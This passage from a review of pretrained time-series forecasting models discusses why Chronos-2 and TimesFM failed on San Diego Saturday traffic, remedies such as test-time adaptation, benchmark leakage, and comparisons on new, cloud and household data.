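| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6 | +8.4 |
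| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7 | −35.2 |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1 | −25.7 |

Errors fell in seven of the nine cases, although the San Diego sensor result changes sign depending on how the sensors are clustered. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in each dataset, yet both models did better during them. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset but raised Chronos-2's error by 29 per cent. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Some monitoring systems rank shifts by distance. These results do not support that practice, although nine cases are too few to rule out a modest positive link.

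Much of the negative correlation probably arises because off-peak traffic is unusual and easy to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost relative to a historical average, the correlation was 0.02, though San Diego weekends were still the worst case.

Whether drift looks harmless also depends on the error measure. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's mean absolute error fell by a third, but there were also fewer vehicles to count, and a percentage-based error rose by 63 per cent.

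Normalization does not fully explain the results. Measuring the distances on windows rescaled to remove changes of level and scale did not help, and the correlation for Wasserstein-1 was still negative, at −0.56. Wasserstein-1 also ignores the order of the readings. A day whose rush hour moved from morning to noon could have the same readings as a usual day, and so a distance of zero from it, but be much harder to forecast.

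### The missing Saturday

The San Diego failure happened almost entirely on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67 per cent higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2 per cent higher on Sundays. TimesFM's error was 34 per cent higher on Saturdays and 10 per cent lower on Sundays.

The length of the window may explain this, though that is an inference from Bishi and colleagues' settings, not an explanation they propose. In San Diego, 512 steps of 15 minutes cover 128 hours, or 5.3 days. By 8 a.m. on Saturday, the window starts on Monday, so it contains five weekdays and nothing from the previous weekend. By noon on Sunday, it includes all of Saturday, so the model has an example of weekend traffic to follow.

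The Saturday shift in traffic recurs every seven days, but a 5.3-day window does not include the previous Saturday, so the shift is close to novel for the model. The model may have learned from other series that traffic often changes at weekends, but Bishi and colleagues gave it no calendar information, so it had no direct way to tell that the day was a Saturday.

The study's tests with shorter windows partly support this explanation. Like the 128-hour window, a 48-hour window omits the previous weekend on Saturdays and includes most of Saturday on Sundays, so if the explanation is right, the two should do about equally well on weekends. The weekend MAE changed by only about 3 per cent, rising from 26.14 to 26.80 vehicles for Chronos-2 and falling from 23.82 to 23.11 for TimesFM. With a 24-hour window, it rose to 29.76 for Chronos-2 and 33.15 for TimesFM, but weekday errors more than doubled.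 One day is probably too short to show even the daily cycle, so the 24-hour result is weak evidence about weekends.

A missing weekend does not always do harm. The other two datasets have readings every five minutes, so 512 steps cover only 43 hours and also leave out the previous weekend. Weekend errors did not rise in either dataset, but weekend speeds may be easier to forecast, which could hide a problem. In Los Angeles, Chronos-2's MAE was 11 per cent above the historical average's over the whole test and 31 per cent above it at weekends, which suggests such a problem. In the Bay Area, however, Chronos-2 beat the historical average by more at weekends than overall.

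The published comparison used only windows shorter than 512 steps, and a full week needs 672. A longer window would test the explanation better. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 steps, which would cover 85 days, including 12 weekends. If the explanation is right, most of the extra error on Saturdays should disappear with a longer window.

Adding a weekend indicator as an input may not be enough. At noon on Saturday, the indicator would have been 0 for the previous five weekdays and 1 only since midnight, so the window would contain very little evidence of its effect. Calendar inputs can also fail when the window is long enough to contain such evidence. Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year on artificial seasonal series, and its error rose in seven of eight settings. In a more encouraging example from Ansari and colleagues, Chronos-2 used an input marking whether a shop was open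 to forecast its reopening after a long closure. They chose that example as an illustration, so it does not show how often such inputs work.

### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

Bishi and colleagues tried several remedies in San Diego. Most of the remedies use Graph WaveNet, a neural network that learns from the local sensors and the links between them. The table gives the weekend MAE in vehicles per 15 minutes.

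| Forecaster | Treatment | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | None | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 | Test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | None | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on all weekday data | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on a small weekday sample | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on an equally small sample of all days | 15.35 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on weekends only | 15.60 |
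| Calendar rule | Chooses a forecaster by the day | 21.57 |

The two small samples were the same size, so the difference between 29.27 and 15.35 comes from including weekends. Adding per-window normalization to Graph WaveNet narrowed the gap between its weekday and weekend errors from 43 to 26 per cent, but its weekend MAE was still 27.85, so adjusting for level and scale was not a substitute for training on weekend traffic.

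Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use. TTRA, the version that Bishi and colleagues tested, adds a small set of adjustable weights to the frozen Chronos-2 and takes one gradient step on each look-back window before forecasting. It uses no future outcomes, so it avoids the feedback delay. The researchers had predicted that it would remove at least a tenth of the weekend penalty. It reduced the loss by 13.1 per cent on weekday validation data but raised the weekend MAE from 26.14 to 27.80. The window explanation would lead us to expect this, because on Saturday the method adapts to a window filled mostly with weekdays, from a starting point that it also learned on weekdays.

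Other test-time adaptation methods use more information. TAFAS, introduced in 2025, trains small correction modules around a frozen forecaster, using outcomes already observed within the forecast horizon. Some of its successors correct a forecast's frequencies, attach lighter modules or adjust the model's internal features. Jeon and colleagues' correction modules, which improved on a frozen forecaster, also learn from outcomes. TTRA's failure is therefore not evidence against these methods, though they still need some of Saturday's data before they can adapt to it. Bishi and colleagues also cite studies, mostly of image classifiers, in which continual adaptation did worse than no adaptation or deteriorated when successive inputs were correlated.

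A much simpler remedy worked, which was to use validation data to choose the best of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average separately for weekdays and weekends. The researchers ended up with Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. This combination had an MAE of 21.57 at weekends and 20.46 overall, compared with 21.70 overall for Chronos-2 alone. Graph WaveNet, trained on all the data, still did better, at 18.50 overall. The historical average is fitted to local data and can go stale, so the combination gives up part of the zero-shot advantage. Choosing a model for weekends also requires data from past weekends, so the method can't help with a novel shift.

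### Benchmarks the models may have seen

Evidence about pretrained models is hard to interpret because their training data may include the data used to test them. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which Meyer and colleagues examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1 per cent could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

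The traffic study's test data may also have been in the models' training data, since the Bay Area and San Diego collections appear in the public training data of Moirai, another pretrained forecaster. Nobody outside the companies that built Chronos-2 and TimesFM can fully check what those models were trained on. But comparing weekdays with weekends in one dataset reduces the concern, because memorized data would probably improve forecasts for both.

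Artificial series avoid the problem by construction. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 of them from nine known processes and compared 12-step forecasts. For every combination of process and series length, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. This maximum ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM 2.5, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 2.22 for AutoARIMA, a program that selects and fits an ARIMA model automatically. But AutoARIMA was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3 when a series contained at least four cycles of a slowly changing seasonal pattern.

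Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, kept test data out of training by using about a billion simulated series and no real ones. The resulting networks beat AutoARIMA on GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, even though the simulator was built on the same family of models as AutoARIMA. Leakage therefore cannot account for all the success of zero-shot forecasting. AutoARIMA was still very strong on shorter and less noisy business series.

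A model also cannot have memorized outcomes recorded after its training. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA had an average scaled error of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because the model extended recent movements in them much too far. For example, it forecast that the interest-rate cuts of 2024 would continue much further than they did.

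### Newly collected data

In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six pretrained models on recent data, including 17 months of electricity demand in Poland. At 12 hours ahead, Chronos-2's error was just under 4 per cent, against 14 per cent for ARIMA. At four weeks ahead, Chronos-2's error was 6.4 per cent and ARIMA's was 19 per cent. The baselines were weak, though, because none of the statistical ones repeated the value from a week earlier, an obvious method for electricity demand.

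Another test used vehicle counts taken every second at a Romanian junction. At 30 minutes ahead, about 93 per cent of outcomes fell outside TimesFM's 80 per cent intervals, while Chronos-2's coverage stayed within 6 percentage points of its target. But the recording lasted only two hours, and the test's rules allowed only two forecasts that long.

Pretrained models had more trouble forecasting a single household's electricity use. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned TimesFM 2.0, which has 500 million parameters, on two years of daily readings. Its MAE was 4.49, while a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained from scratch reached 4.28. They conclude that small specialised models can be the better choice. However, their zero-shot results include an MAE of 3.78 for TiRex, another pretrained model,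 with the same window and horizon. If the two tests used comparable data, the most accurate model in the paper was a pretrained one with no local training.

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, locally trained forecasters usually won.

### Cloud workloads

Results on cloud computing data have changed quickly. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, found that simple linear methods consistently beat the pretrained models of the time. In one example, moving the start of the forecast by one step turned a reasonable forecast from Moirai into a chaotic one. By June 2026, however, *CloudCons* (2026) reported that newer pretrained models beat both statistical methods and neural networks trained on the target data.

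*CloudCons* attributes part of the pretrained models' success to cloud data in their training collections. A burst of activity may be new for one server but resemble bursts on the thousands of others a model was trained on, much as Dubai's record rain was new locally but had precedents in a global weather model's training data. This is probably the best reason to expect pretrained models to help with novel shifts. It also means that success on cloud data may not carry over to a field with little public data.

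### A practitioner's objections

*Against Time Series Foundation Models* (shako, 2026), an essay by a forecaster who has worked at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, argues that the gains from pretraining are small. The best models reduce error by about 35 to 40 per cent compared with the very basic method of repeating the last seasonal cycle. According to the essay, Google's model barely beats N-BEATS, a network that a desktop computer could train in 2019. The essay also argues that benchmarks favour orderly series because people collect and publish those.

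The claim about N-BEATS does not hold on every benchmark. Chen and Wang report GIFT-Eval scores from July 2026 on a scale where repeating the last cycle scores 1 and lower is better. Chronos-2 scored 0.485 and TimesFM 2.5 scored 0.490, compared with 0.816 for N-BEATS and 0.912 for AutoARIMA. The score measures the quality of forecast ranges as well as central forecasts, which puts N-BEATS at a disadvantage because its original design gives single values. But DeepAR, an older network that does forecast ranges, also did much worse than Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, scoring 0.853.

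Pretrained models may lose their advantage on less orderly series. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 did no better than simple summaries of past values on artificial demand data that were zero about 70 per cent of the time. Yet pretrained models do well on some irregular series. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on respiratory infections in 31 European countries between October 2024 and January 2026. It beat the official ensemble, which combines the forecasts of specialist teams, when forecasting more than one week ahead, though part of the test period came before the model's release.

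shako expects forecasting to be done by general AI agents that study each problem and fit a suitable statistical model to it, rather than by ever larger forecasting models. An agent that checked the calendar could have noticed that 512 steps of San Diego data leave out the previous Saturday. The benchmark comparisons by Ansari and colleagues and by Chen and Wang include no such agent, so they do not test this prediction.
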